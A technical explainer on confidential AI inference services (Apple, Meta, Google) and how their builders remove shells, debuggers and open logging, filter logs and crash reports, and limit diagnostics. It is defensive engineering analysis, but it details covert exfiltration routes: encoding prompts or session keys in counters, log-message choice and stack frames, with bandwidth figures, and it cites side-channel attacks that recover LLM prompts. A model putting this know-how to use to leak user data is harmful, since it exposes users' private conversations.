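People outside NVIDIA can't easily confirm these details because NVIDIA hasn't published full specifications. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced together how the system works from scattered sources. The main processor has test ports too, and a builder should get the chip maker to confirm that production parts lock them.

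### How a client rejects a node with debugging on

The check has to happen on the user's device, because an operator who turned on debugging could also turn off a check on the server. WhatsApp does roughly the following before it sends a message to Meta's nodes:

1. It follows the signature on the attestation back to AMD's root key, a copy of which is built into the app. This confirms that a genuine AMD chip produced the attestation.
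2. It looks in the attestation for a random number that it has just sent, which rules out an old attestation, and for a hash of the node's public key, which rules out one borrowed from another machine.
3. It compares the guest's policy with the policy built into the app. A node that allows debugging should fail here, even if all its software is genuine.
4. It checks that the transparency log's operator has signed the measurements, and that none of them appear on the list of withdrawn releases.

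If any step fails, the app refuses the connection and the node never receives the message.

Meta says that the app contains the required guest policy, but its description doesn't list the individual settings. A researcher could find the debug setting by reverse-engineering the app. An easier way to check a particular node is to export a report of one's requests from WhatsApp. The report includes the node's attestation, and AMD's attestations always contain the policy field.

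A server operator can't loosen a policy built into WhatsApp. Meta itself could, since it writes the app, but it would have to ship a new version to users' phones, where researchers could find the change.

Meta's guest, rather than the phone, checks the GPU. It does this while starting, and shuts down if the GPU's attestation doesn't match the values NVIDIA publishes. This is reasonable because the code that checks the GPU is part of the guest's measured software. But if that check were careless, the phone wouldn't detect the problem, even if its own checks were done correctly. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source alternative for Intel processors and H100 GPUs. It combines the attestations of both chips so that users don't have to rely on a single provider for the whole chain.

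### Debug and research builds

Engineers and outside researchers still need a debugger, so the usual solution is a separate build that includes the removed tools. That build must never receive real users' data.

Apple's Virtual Research Environment runs the node's software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple says the programs above the kernel run exactly as they do on a real node, while the kernel and boot process have small changes to suit a virtual machine. Anyone with a recent Mac and 16 GB of memory can download a release, start it, send requests to a demonstration model, modify the software and attach a debugger. The security guide also lists a "research variant" for deeper work.

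A user's phone won't send a prompt to one of these virtual machines. If the researcher has modified the software, its measurement no longer matches the logged release. Even if it did match, the Mac would lack the certificate that Apple gives each server after inspecting its hardware. That certificate depends on a key inside the server's Secure Enclave. An operator also shouldn't be able to load a research build's trust cache on a production server, because Apple approves each trust cache for a particular node.

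Apple has promised researchers access to live nodes in Google Cloud in "research mode". These nodes would have real hardware identities, so a hardware certificate wouldn't be enough to tell them apart from production servers. Apple didn't explain in its announcement how a phone will distinguish them. A sound design would include the mode in a part of the attestation that every phone checks, and would require a restart that erases memory before a node could change modes.

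Meta separates its builds by namespace, a label attached to each entry in the transparency log. The production version of the first server a phone contacts is labeled "prod.pc.orchestrator.cvm". The app rejects a log entry with any other label for that server, so a test build with its own label gets no messages, even though its log entry is valid.

This only works if debug builds never get a production label. If an engineer mistakenly published one with that label, phones would accept it until Meta withdrew it. Meta keeps a list of withdrawn releases partly for such accidents and publishes a new signed copy every three hours. But each copy remains valid for 24 hours, so phones might accept a withdrawn build for most of a day if the node running it kept presenting an old copy. A builder can reduce the risk by having the release system search every production image for shells, debuggers and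 interpreters, and block any image that contains one.

### Checking that the tools are gone

An attestation identifies the software on a node but doesn't establish that the software behaves well, so someone has to examine the program. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) stresses that belief in a program's good behaviour still rests on trust.

The absence of a shell is relatively easy to check. A researcher can list every program in Apple's published image and compare the list with the trust cache, without any source code. Ruling out a command interpreter hidden inside a program with a legitimate purpose is much harder.

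Source code would help with that if researchers could show that it matches the software on the node. They can when a build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of confidential-computing software, found that reproducible builds are still the exception. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Apple's builds aren't reproducible either. Apple has also stripped the symbols, the function names that make a compiled program easier to follow. Publishing them would give operators no extra access to a node, so this seems like an easy improvement.

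Dittmar and colleagues also found a case where the published source and the live service differ. A device sends Apple's nodes a token to prove that it may use the service, and in Apple's source code the node checks the token's signature. The researchers overwrote the signature with zeros and the service still answered, so the check apparently isn't active. This doesn't give operators access to anyone's prompts, and an attacker would still need a second, valid token to use the service. But a researcher who had only read the source would have thought the check was active, and could make the same mistake about a debugging feature that the source appears to disable.

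The evidence for each removed tool therefore varies in strength:

| Removed tool | What enforces its absence | What evidence shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote shell | Apple and Meta leave it out; Meta's guest also has no network interface | The software images, which outsiders can search, and measurements that match the log |
| Debugger for running programs | Apple: no Developer Mode and no debugging tools. Meta: a minimal image | The same images; for Developer Mode, also Apple's published attestation code |
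| Programs added later | Apple: the trust cache. Meta: a container that loads once per boot | The attestation, together with an examination of the code that enforces the rule |
| Code generated at runtime | Apple: no memory regions for JIT compilers. Meta: weights-only model files, but probably a Python interpreter | For Apple, tests on a research build; for Meta, inspection of the container |
| Host's debug access to guest memory | The AMD or Intel processor, if the debug bit is off | The policy or attributes field in the signed attestation, if the client reads it |
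| GPU developer mode | The guest's check of the GPU at startup | The GPU's attestation, and the guest's code for checking it |
| GPU test port and performance counters | The GPU, in CC-On mode | The GPU's attestation for the mode; NVIDIA's word for what the mode locks |

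## Replacing open logging with approved fields and counters

Engineers who can't log in to a node depend on the data it sends out, mostly logs and metrics. A log is a program's running record of events, and a metric is a number measured repeatedly, such as processor usage. On an ordinary server, programs can write anything to the log, and a collector copies all of it to a central store. If a builder removes the shell but keeps this arrangement, operators can still read any logged prompts in the central store.

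### How prompts get into ordinary logs

Most of these leaks are accidents. A programmer wants to know why requests fail, so they write an error message that includes the text the program couldn't process. Documentation from Kubermatic, which makes software for managing Kubernetes, describes a similar case in which a component finds a fault in a configuration object and logs the whole object, including personal data in fields unrelated to the fault. An inference server that logs a malformed request in full also logs the prompt in it.

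A failing program usually also prints a stack trace, the list of functions that were running at the time. The function names and line numbers are harmless because they come from the program. But the trace normally ends with the error message, and many error-reporting tools add each function's arguments, including the prompt passed to the function that splits it into tokens.

Engineers also deliberately turn on request logging when troubleshooting, as in the slow-afternoon example. Apple describes a case in which a new release adds routine logging that inadvertently captures user data, and outside researchers have no way to notice.

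Kubermatic recommends reviewing logs before sharing them, and filtering them in the collection pipeline with tools such as Presidio, which search for personal data. This is sensible for an ordinary company, but it doesn't keep operators out. The prompt leaves the node before it reaches the filter, so whoever runs the pipeline can read it. The tools also look for data such as names and card numbers, so they can miss a sentence like "I think I'm going to leave my husband", which contains neither.

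A program can instead mask values before they reach the log. Apple's *Recording Private Data in the System Log* shows an entry from a Mac in which the result of a security check appears only as the word "private". An engineer investigating a problem would want to see the full result, and on a Mac can do so by turning on the recording of private data. A node that shuts out its operators can't have that setting, so its builder has to decide beforehand which parts of a result are safe to record.

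### Refusing everything by default

Apple, Meta and Google all start from the rule that nothing leaves a node unless someone has approved its form in advance. They enforce this with an allowlist, which blocks everything not on it. If someone forgets to add an entry, an engineer loses a useful message, but the omission doesn't expose a prompt, as it could with a list of forbidden items.

Meta also requires the filter to be part of the measured software, so that the attestation covers it. Changing the filter's rules requires a reviewed code change. Operating system logs may not be exported at all. Engineers who need that information have to request it through remote diagnostics, a fixed set of commands they can send to a node without logging in.

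The filter is ordinary software and can have bugs. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can prevent a node from keeping a copy of a request, so the privacy of the decrypted text depends on the programs that handle it.

### One message through Meta's pipeline

Free-text log messages are the hardest kind to control because a program can put anything in them. Meta still allows some to leave, probably because existing software such as vLLM writes its logs this way.

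Suppose the serving program writes two lines. One records that a worker process restarted after 12 seconds. The other records that the program couldn't parse a request, and quotes the beginning of it. The lines then go through these steps:

1. The program prints both lines to its standard output or standard error, the usual places for a Linux program's messages. Meta configures each service with its own identifier, so the logging system knows which service wrote them.
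2. rsyslog, a widely used Linux logging program, looks up the rules for that identifier. It saves both lines, unfiltered, to a file inside the guest, and also passes them to a program called rsyslog-exporter.
3. The exporter compares each line with the approved patterns. "Base filters" cover the services that Meta's infrastructure team puts in every guest, such as the attestation agent. "Service filters" cover the application, and its owners write them after going through their own logs. The restart message matches a pattern. The parsing error doesn't, so the exporter drops it.
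4. The exporter packages the restart message with OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for logs and metrics, and sends it out of the guest over VSOCK.
5. A gateway outside the guest converts the message to Meta's own format and forwards it to the logging system, where engineers can search for it.

The filtering happens inside the guest, so an administrator on the host sees only the restart message.

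How much this protects users depends on how narrowly the owners write the patterns. The pattern for the restart message has to allow for a changing number. If it accepts only digits there, a prompt can't get through. But if a pattern accepts any text after the word "error", the parsing message goes out with the user's words in it, and the attestation is still valid. Meta puts the filters in the guest's image, which it makes available to eligible researchers. A researcher examining the guest should look first for patterns that accept free text.

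Operators have no shell to open the unfiltered file in step 2, but an attacker who broke into the guest might find fragments in it of requests that had finished long before. Any diagnostic command that returns files would also have to exclude this one. Meta says that its guests store no persistent data and that it reboots them regularly, but it doesn't say how long the file lasts between reboots. A builder copying the design would do better to leave the file out unless the diagnostic tools need it.

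The rules are also slow to change. During an incident, an engineer may discover that the filter is dropping the message they need. Letting that message through requires a new pattern, a review, a new image, an entry in the transparency log and new virtual machines. Meta normally releases its base image once a week.

### The setup phase

Meta lets all of a guest's logs leave unfiltered during a short "setup phase", which runs from launch until the guest has generated a TLS key pair and linked it to its attestation.

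The exception is useful because a lot can go wrong at this stage. If a software package doesn't match its expected hash or the GPU fails its check, the guest shuts down and can no longer receive diagnostic commands. The exception is also safe because a phone encrypts its messages only to a node that has proved which key it holds, so no user's message can reach the guest before the key exists.

Unfiltered logging becomes dangerous as soon as a key exists, even before the first user connects. If the code that generates the key also logs the private half in a debugging message, an operator who controls the network could use the key to impersonate the node and read what the phone sends. Meta says it ends the unfiltered phase to stop key material from leaking, but describes the phase as ending when the key pair exists and the attestation covers it. A builder should switch the filter on slightly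 earlier, before running any code that generates a key.

The guest can't go back to the setup phase. Otherwise an operator could wait until users had connected and then reopen the logs. An operator can still restart the machine to get a new setup phase, so nothing from the previous session may survive a restart. If the unfiltered log file were on a persistent disk, for instance, the new session could send out messages from the previous session before the filter came on.

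### Structured logs and redaction

Structured logs, whose fields and permitted contents are defined in advance, avoid many of the problems with patterns. Meta sends these records to Scuba, its internal log analysis system, where each field becomes a column in a table. Meta's example has fields for the request ID, the operation, the class of error and a redacted stack trace.

Each approved field also needs limits on what it can contain, because a field called "error" can hold a whole prompt if it accepts any text. The next table shows how a strict builder might define Meta's four fields and a hypothetical fifth for input length.

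| Field | Permitted contents | What this keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Request ID | A random number generated on the node | An identifier that systems outside the node could link to a user |
| Operation | One item from a fixed list, such as "summarize" | Free text |
| Error class | One item from a fixed list | Error messages that quote the input |
| Stack trace | Function names and line numbers from the released software | Arguments, local variables and the final error message |
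| Input length | One of eight ranges | An exact length, which an operator could match to encrypted traffic |

Meta says the main purpose of this filtering is to redact error traces correctly. This makes sense because the trace is the only field in its example that a program fills with whatever happened to be in memory.

Meta's structured logs have a weaker safeguard than its free-text logs in one way. A separate program, the exporter, filters the free text, so a mistake in the application doesn't affect the filter. With structured logs, the application redacts its own fields and then sends the record towards the gateway itself. The team that owns the application also fully controls which fields exist. If that team makes a mistake in the redaction code, apparently no second filter would catch it. A builder could add one with little work by having a separate program check every outgoing record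 against the table of permitted contents.

### Measurements of the system

Metrics are simpler, and they answer many of an engineer's first questions during an incident. Meta's guests export these measurements of the system:

- processor and memory use for the whole guest, without a breakdown by process
- the amount of disk space in use
- the GPU's utilization, memory use, temperature and power draw.

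A small collector inside the guest produces these figures at a time resolution that Meta considers safe but doesn't state. Engineers lose the breakdown by process, so in the slow-afternoon example, the engineer could see that the processor was fully busy but not which program was responsible. Engineers may be able to get more detail through remote diagnostics, though Meta limits how often they can ask.

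Meta also reads some information from the GPU through a separate monitoring interface that doesn't go through the guest. In confidential mode, this interface exposes only what Meta calls non-sensitive metrics. Meta started with device information such as the firmware version and expects to collect more over time. An assessor would need to repeat the review as Meta collects more.

Each service also has its own counters, such as the number of requests completed or failed. Meta uses FB303, an interface that lets other programs read a service's current counters. The Task Manager, which runs outside the guest, reads them through this interface and passes them to a monitoring agent on the host. The service's owners configure which counters go on to Meta's central system. This reduces clutter but doesn't keep any counters private from the host, which has already received them all.

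### Apple's audited logs

Apple left general-purpose logging out of its nodes. Only "pre-specified, structured, and audited logs and metrics" can leave, after several independent layers of review.

Apple also runs a background program called splunkloggingd, presumably named after Splunk, a commercial product for storing and searching logs. Apple says the program filters the logs a node can emit, to protect against accidental disclosure, so programs on the node evidently still produce log entries that mustn't leave it. Apple published the program's source code in October 2024, under a licence that allows people to study it. According to the notes with the code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Private Cloud Compute (PCC)*, the published components implement security mechanisms or "apply privacy policies".

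Apple's posts don't list the approved fields. The security guide has a page called "Management & Operations", which covers "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities", according to the contents list recorded by ConductAtlas. That summary could describe a very strict system or a fairly loose one. An assessor should find out where splunkloggingd gets its rules and whether they are among the settings that can change while a node is running.

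Reading the code isn't enough, because Dittmar and colleagues found a check in Apple's published source that wasn't active in the live service. A researcher can also run tests in the Virtual Research Environment, which runs the same programs as a node. One test would be to send the demonstration model a prompt containing an unusual phrase, cause as many kinds of error as possible, and search everything that splunkloggingd tries to send for that phrase. Finding it could earn a bounty from Apple, which offers up to $50,000 for an accidental disclosure caused by a deployment or configuration mistake, and up to $250,000 for a remote attack that gets request data outside the trust boundary.

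### Google's default and its aggregate statistics

Google's November 2025 paper describes one set of rules for egress, meaning data leaving the system, that covers monitoring, logs and core dumps. Google sets a rule for each item of data according to its sensitivity, and the default is no egress. Covering these routes together is a good idea because the same prompt can leak through any of them, and different teams often manage them. Google doesn't publish the list of items it permits, so outsiders can't assess the exceptions to the default.

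Google also wants to know how people use its products, for example how many ask for a summary of a recording. Counters on individual nodes are poorly suited to this because a count of one describes a single person's activity. Google instead uses confidential federated analytics, in which protected servers collect and combine individual records, and Google's staff see only anonymous statistics such as differentially private totals. The software that combines the records is open source and runs in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, and Google says outsiders can verify its privacy properties. Because these servers handle individual users' data, any assessment of the service has to include them in the trust boundary.

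Differential privacy limits how much a published statistic can depend on any one person. In its basic form, it requires that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection.

For a count in which each person adds at most one, the standard method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. With ε = 1, including or excluding one person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 2.7, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If 10,000 people used a feature, the published figure will be within five of the true count more than 99% of the time. If only one person used it, the figure might be minus one, zero, one or two, so a reader can't tell with any confidence whether anyone used the feature.

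Publishing a count repeatedly weakens the protection. If a system published the same count every minute for a day, with fresh noise each time, anyone could average the 1,440 results. The noise in the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.04, small enough to reveal the exact count. A system therefore needs a limit on the total ε across everything it publishes about the same people. Google's paper gives no values for ε, so "differentially private" could mean strong protection or very little.

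These totals are also of limited use to an on-call engineer because they cover thousands of people over some period and can't show which node is slow. A service still needs some ordinary metrics from each machine.

### Can a number contain a prompt?

Meta exports its service counters without filtering them inside the guest, because they are numbers and "don't contain user data". It also has each service's owners review the counters they export. Meta is right about honestly written counters, since one can learn almost nothing about what anyone typed from the number of failed requests.

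But a computer stores text as numbers, and a 64-bit counter has room for eight characters of English. A program could put the first eight characters of a prompt in one counter, the next eight in another, and so on. An engineer looking at a dashboard would see large, meaningless numbers.

The maximum data rate of a set of counters is the number of counters times the bits in each, divided by the time between readings. A service that exports 1,000 64-bit counters every 10 seconds could send out up to 6,400 bits a second, or about 69 MB a day. Exporting only 50 counters once a minute, each rounded to one of 16 levels (4 bits), would lower the limit to 200 bits a minute, or about 36 kB a day.

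| Counters from one node | Most per reading | Most per day | Time to send a 2,000-character prompt | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 64 bits, every 10 seconds | 8,000 bytes | 69 MB | One reading | One reading |
| 50 with 16 levels, every minute | 25 bytes | 36 kB | 80 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 50 with 16 levels, every hour | 25 bytes | 600 bytes | 80 hours | 2 hours |

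The smaller set cuts the capacity by a factor of almost 2,000. That makes copying everyone's conversations impractical, but it doesn't protect one short message, particularly if the program compresses the text first. The last column is more worrying because an operator who had recorded a user's encrypted traffic would need only the session's key to read all of it. Even with hourly readings, the program could leak that key in an afternoon.

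These are upper limits, and normal counters carry far less information. Memory use, for example, doesn't jump between arbitrary values from one reading to the next, and nobody can reconstruct a paragraph of text from it. To use the capacity, code must deliberately encode prompts or keys as counter values. That code could come from a malicious employee, a compromised software library, or an attacker who has taken over the serving program while it runs.

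Restricting counters to numbers is therefore only part of the protection. The rest comes from reviewing the code that sets them. Meta requires more than one person to review changes to its guests, and eligible researchers can examine the resulting programs, so an employee who added code to leak data through the counters would run a considerable risk of being caught. Review doesn't cover code that an attacker introduces by exploiting a bug in a running program. Limits on the size and frequency of the counters still help in that case, if a separate program enforces them.

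In Meta's design, the Task Manager outside the guest controls how often it requests service counters. Meta describes a safe time resolution for the system measurements and rate limits for some diagnostic operations, but no similar limit for these counters. An operator who controls the host might be able to get new values many times a second. A guest can prevent this by updating the values it reports only once a minute, however often the host requests them.

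A program can also encode data in its choice of approved log messages. If it can choose freely among 32 messages, each one carries five bits, and 1,000 carry 625 bytes. A design that limits the counters should also limit the number of log messages.

Counters can also leak user text by accident. Some programs create counter names while they run, such as one for each kind of error. If part of a name comes from the request, the user's text leaves in the name, even though every value is a number. Meta says its application owners define the counters explicitly, which should prevent this if it means that the names are fixed too.

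A counter can reveal private information when few people are using a node. Suppose it counts the messages that a classifier has flagged as being about self-harm. If the count goes up by one in a minute when the node handled a single request, an operator who can see where that request came from learns that the sender's message was flagged. Meta hides the size of traffic to its classifiers for this sort of reason, and a counter of their results could undo that protection. Builders can leave such counters out, or combine them across many nodes inside the trust boundary before anyone sees them.

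### What timing, sizes and utilization reveal

Operators might also learn something from measurements that nobody has tampered with, because a model's workload depends on what it is reading and writing. This is a side channel, like the one the Prime and Probe attack uses.

Length is the easiest thing to infer from timing. A model first processes the whole prompt in one pass and then generates the answer a token at a time. *PAGE404* (2026) detected these two phases from delays in moving blocks of memory used by a GPU. In a test with 20 prompts on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, it found that running time rose linearly with the number of tokens read and written. An attacker who knows which model is running, and has practised on a copy, can therefore estimate the length of the prompt and the answer.

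A request's length can distinguish a one-line question from a pasted contract, even though it doesn't reveal the text. A GPU utilization figure updated many times a second might also show when a request starts and ends. A production server usually works on many requests at once, which should make any single one harder to pick out.

Data sizes can reveal more than timing. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes earlier research that inferred an online assistant's answers from the lengths of its encrypted packets. This works when a service sends each token as soon as the model produces it, because longer tokens make longer packets. A counter of bytes sent would expose the same sequence of lengths if an operator could read it after every token. If the operator reads it once a minute on a busy node, it gives only a total for many answers. The paper's own attack recovered the text of prompts and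 answers by observing a processor's memory cache while a model ran locally, which requires far more detailed information than any of Meta's metrics provide.

*SparLeak* (2026) found a leak in models that use sparse attention, which saves time by looking back at only some of the earlier text. The parts of memory that the model reads therefore depend on what the text is about. On a shared GPU, the attack used this pattern to infer attributes of a user's query and recover tokens. This is a reason to keep detailed memory-access counters private, and NVIDIA's confidential mode already disables the GPU's performance counters. The attack doesn't show that reporting total memory use is dangerous.

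Power draw raises a concern because physical measurements have exposed text in other settings. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) recorded electromagnetic signals from the processors of small devices running a model, trained a second model to recover the generated tokens from those signals, and then inferred some of the prompt's meaning. The power figure on an operations dashboard is a single number for a whole GPU, and it would keep almost none of that detail if it is averaged over seconds or minutes.

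All four attacks used finer measurements than these services say they export. No published research appears to examine how much an operator could learn about prompts from coarse utilization figures on a busy confidential server. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, says that even the better-known side channels, such as access to the KV cache, have not been studied systematically in protected environments. Meta's claim that its time resolution is safe is a reasonable engineering judgement, but nobody outside the company has tested it.

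### Coarser and slower measurements

The cautious response is to export less detail, less often. Averaging utilization over each minute hides individual requests better than sampling it once a minute, because a sample describes a single instant, and perhaps a single request, while an average blends all the requests in that minute. Averaging doesn't help if there was only one request, and a count of tokens processed would then give its exact length. A node could therefore hold back its figures until it has served some minimum number of people.

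Replacing open logging with approved fields and counters makes faults harder to find. Suppose a GPU normally runs at 50% and a bug pushes it to 100% for six seconds in every minute, long enough to annoy many users. The one-minute average is 55%. If the node rounds its readings to 16 levels, each covering about six percentage points, 50% and 55% fall in the same level, so the engineer sees a flat graph.

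It is better to look for the fault inside the node, where fine measurements can't leak. The node can check its GPU many times a second and export one approved number, the count of stalls longer than five seconds in the past minute, with a maximum of 15. That number takes four bits, and the engineer would have seen the problem from it straight away. But this only works if somebody thought of stalls before the release. For faults nobody anticipated, engineers have to use remote diagnostics or reproduce the problem on a test machine with made-up prompts.

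## Diagnosing crashes and faults without logging in

When a program crashes on an ordinary server, engineers usually have a core dump and a crash report, a short text file describing what the program was doing when it failed. A node that blocks operator access can't export core dumps of any program that handles prompts, and it can export crash reports only after removing anything that came from a user.

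### What goes into a crash report

Most of a crash report is a stack trace. The stack is the part of memory where a program keeps track of functions it has started but not finished. Each of these functions has a frame there, which holds its local variables and a return address, the point in the code where execution resumes when the function ends. The crash reporter produces the trace by listing the return addresses and translating them into function names.

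The report may also include the contents of the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on. On a modern server, most registers hold eight bytes, which could be a memory address, a counter or eight characters of someone's prompt. Some crash reporters also include a sample of the memory near the failure.

Programs can also record a message and a numeric cause just before a likely crash, using *crashlog_private.h*, a file in Apple's open-source system code. The cause goes into a register. Keeping every register in the crash report may leak part of a prompt, but a filter that removes them all also removes the cause.

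Many faults can be diagnosed without user data. Objective-See, which publishes research on Mac security, uses the crash report from a small program that deliberately writes to memory address zero to show how to find the cause without the source code.

Diagnosing harder bugs takes more evidence. In the early days of Google Cloud's virtual-machine service, security engineers loaded crash dumps into the debugger gdb. They could see, for instance, whether a program had been running instructions from memory that wasn't meant to hold code, a possible sign of an attack. Engineers can't do this by hand without a dump, but a node could run that particular check itself and export a yes or no.

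### Core dumps and the Storm-0558 case

A core dump from a model server may well contain whole conversations as well as the prompts in progress, because a service that stores nothing between requests must receive the history again each time. WhatsApp works this way. Meta also keeps the KV cache only for the duration of each request, which should leave less data from earlier users in memory.

A dump of the program that handles encrypted connections can also contain session keys, which would expose any traffic an operator had recorded.

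Companies that collect crash reports make exceptions for customers who handle sensitive data. ClickHouse, a database company, collects crash reports from its cloud services unless the customer opts out, but it automatically excludes services that must comply with US health-privacy rules or payment-card rules.

The best-known case of a crash dump blamed for leaking a key is Microsoft's. In July 2023 the company described how Storm-0558, a hacking group operating from China, had used a stolen signing key to forge login tokens and get into Outlook email accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), published that September, describes the most probable route of the theft, which the company no longer had the logs to confirm. A system that signed tokens for consumer accounts crashed in April 2021 and left a dump. Software should have kept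 the key out of the dump, but a timing bug let it in, and nobody noticed. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network, where scanners also missed the key. The group later compromised the account of an engineer who had access to that environment.

Microsoft corrected the account on 12 March 2024. It had not found any crash dump containing the key. The timing bug had affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, and not whether the key could be in it. Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that operational errors let key material out, and that the group reached it in a debugging environment through the engineer's account. (Since August 2024, Microsoft has called the group Antique Typhoon.)

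The case suggests that moving material out of a closed production system is dangerous, because more people can reach the debugging system, and so can anyone who steals their logins. It is only weak evidence that crash dumps leak keys. Microsoft now forbids staff to take such dumps out of production.

### Turning core dumps off

Google disabled core dumps in the production programs of Private AI Compute, and in 2025 it had the security firm NCC Group verify this. NCC Group read the configuration of the three programs that Google says are the only ones to process raw user data. It then watched by screen share as Google made each program crash, and no dump appeared.

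The tool that Google's engineers use to investigate crashes still showed them each program's standard error, the stream to which programs print error messages, so they could have seen any prompt quoted in a message. Google replied that it tags all processing of user data, and that its logging software removes any "non-literal string", meaning text that a programmer didn't type into the source code, from messages produced under that tag. For example, the software would keep the words "could not parse request" but remove the request itself.

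Google said this could fail if someone deliberately bypasses it, if someone changes the configuration, or if the redaction has a bug. It relies on code review for the first two and automated tests for the third. NCC Group rated the problem as informational, its lowest level, but had to rely on Google's assurance that the stream never contains private data.

Google's rule can remove harmless details, such as the name of a missing system file. *Log and error redactability*, from Cockroach Labs, another database company, describes a more selective method. The company's software marks the unsafe values in each message and replaces only those with an "×" before a crash report leaves the customer's system. This leaves engineers more of the message, but it depends on the unsafe values being marked correctly.

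NCC Group also found that the program serving the model had two settings that enabled remote core dumps. Google said the feature collects only metadata and doesn't expose memory. The serving program holds the prompts and the KV cache, so an assessor should ask to see what a dump contains.

A builder using Linux has to turn off several mechanisms that dump memory. The usual limit on the size of core dumps has no effect if the system passes them to another program instead of writing them to a file, as many Linux distributions do. GPU dumps have their own settings. An operator can also use gcore to dump a process that hasn't crashed, but the strictest Yama setting prevents this.

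### Meta's example of a buffer overrun

A crash report can leak a prompt even if it contains only stack frames. Meta's example is a buffer overrun, in which a program copies more data into a space than the space can hold.

Suppose a function sets aside 64 bytes on the stack for a short piece of text, and a bug lets it copy in a message of 384 characters. The last 320 characters overwrite whatever comes next on the stack, including the return addresses of other functions. When the program tries to use one of those addresses, it crashes.

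The crash reporter now has to read a damaged stack. A naive reporter might assume that each of the next 40 eight-byte slots holds a return address and print all 40 as numbers. Those numbers contain all 320 bytes of the overrun, about 55 words of English. If the first eight characters were "my docto", the first number would be 0x6f74636f6420796d. Each pair of digits after the 0x is the code for one character, in reverse order, so anyone with the report can turn the numbers back into text.

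Meta's reporter leaves out any frame it can't resolve. A genuine return address falls inside one of the known ranges of memory that the program and its libraries occupy. On the AMD processors Meta uses, the addresses of a program's code begin with at least one zero byte. No letter, space or punctuation mark has the code zero, so a slot filled with eight characters of ordinary English can't hold a valid code address. The number above is therefore outside the known ranges, and the reporter drops all 40 frames because it can't resolve them.

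A few characters at the end of the message might still leak. If the text stops partway through a slot, it replaces only the last few bytes of a real address, and the result may still point inside the same library. The reporter would then print a plausible but wrong location, from which someone could work out those characters. Printing function names without exact positions hides most of this information.

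Compilers can add a check that catches many overruns by placing a random value next to the buffer and stopping the program if that value changes. Meta compiles its guest's kernel with this check. It makes an attack harder, but the user's text is already on the stack when the program stops, so the reporter still needs its filter.

When the crash reporter drops frames that message text has overwritten, engineers lose that text, which would have shown them at once what kind of message caused the crash and how long it was. The text had already destroyed the genuine addresses in those frames. The reporter may also drop good frames, such as those from GPU libraries that generate code while running, if it doesn't recognise the code. A builder can make up for some of this loss by exporting the type of error, the software version and the number of dropped frames. That number should be given as a range,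 because the exact figure shows roughly how long the message was.

Filtering frames doesn't stop deliberate leaks. Malicious code could encode data in the sequence of genuine addresses it puts on the stack, much as it could in a sequence of approved log messages. With 10,000 functions to choose from, each frame can carry about 13 bits, so a 40-frame report can carry about 66 bytes, twice the size of a typical encryption key. The node should therefore limit how many crash reports it sends, as well as what they contain.

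Meta gives the dropped frames as one example of its approach and doesn't describe what happens to registers or error messages.

### Apple's nodes

Apple requires that no user data remain on a node after the node sends its response, even for logging or debugging. A crash report containing part of a prompt would break that rule. Apple's announcements don't describe how its nodes redact crash reports, but the "Management & Operations" page of its security guide covers debugging and may explain this.

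A researcher could also adapt the unusual-phrase test for Apple's logs to crash reports, by adding a deliberate crash to the program that handles prompts in Apple's Virtual Research Environment. They should then search the crash report for the phrase and for its reversed numeric form, as in Meta's example. The result would be weaker evidence about kernel crashes, because the environment's kernel isn't identical to a real node's.

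### Meta's remote diagnostics service

Crash reports describe programs that have stopped. For a program that is running badly, Meta's engineers send commands to a service called TEE Secure Analysis, or TSA. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, a general term for protected systems such as confidential virtual machines.) A command goes through these steps:

1. An engineer sends it to the Task Manager, which checks an access list to see whether that engineer may use the service.
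2. A client program outside the guest passes the command in over VSOCK.
3. The TSA service inside the guest applies any rate limit, collects the information and sends it back.

Meta says the service offers a small, fixed set of operations and that the same command always does the same thing. The service is part of the guest's image, which the attestation covers, and operators can't add a command without a new release. It doesn't depend on the rest of Meta's infrastructure, which makes it easier for a researcher to run and study elsewhere. Meta hasn't published the list of commands or the rate limits, so a reader of its white paper can't judge how strict they are. An eligible researcher could find them in the program.

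The access list is useful for ordinary management, because when an engineer changes jobs, Meta can remove them from the list without releasing a new guest. But it does little to protect users from Meta, because the list is outside the guest, and an administrator of the host could change it or perhaps send commands straight to the guest. The safe assumption is that anyone at the company can send any command as often as the guest allows. Only the code inside the guest limits what they get back.

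Google also uses access lists for its administration commands, and has two sets. The broader set applies while the service is loading and allows work such as repairs. A stricter set replaces it once the service is running, and according to Google, returning to the broader set requires a fresh installation. NCC Group thought the lists were reasonable but didn't examine how Google enforces them.

### When a command becomes a shell

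NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* gives operators of confidential model servers this rule: "enough signal to debug availability, not enough to reconstruct confidential payloads". A diagnostic service can follow that rule at first and later break it. For example, an engineer might add a command that displays one log file, then a colleague might let it accept a file name, and soon the command can open any file on the node.

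Four tests help to show how far this has gone:

| Test | Acceptable | Too close to a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Can the operator supply arbitrary arguments? | Show the status of one of six named services | Show any file, given its path |
| Can it read memory? | Report how much memory the server is using | Return the bytes at a given address |
| What do repeated queries reveal? | A queue length that the node updates once a minute | The exact queue length, as often as anyone asks |
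| Can it single out a user? | An error rate over at least 1,000 requests | A trace of the request with a given ID |

Accepting arbitrary arguments is the most common problem with diagnostic tools, because it makes them much more convenient. On a guest like Meta's, a command that accepted any path could return the unfiltered log file that is meant to stay inside the guest. A fixed set of choices is safer than a filter that rejects dangerous paths, since the filter's author has to anticipate every dangerous path.

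Commands that read memory are unacceptable, even if they return only tiny amounts. At eight bytes per call, copying a 2,000-character prompt would take 250 calls, but copying a 256-bit key would take only four.

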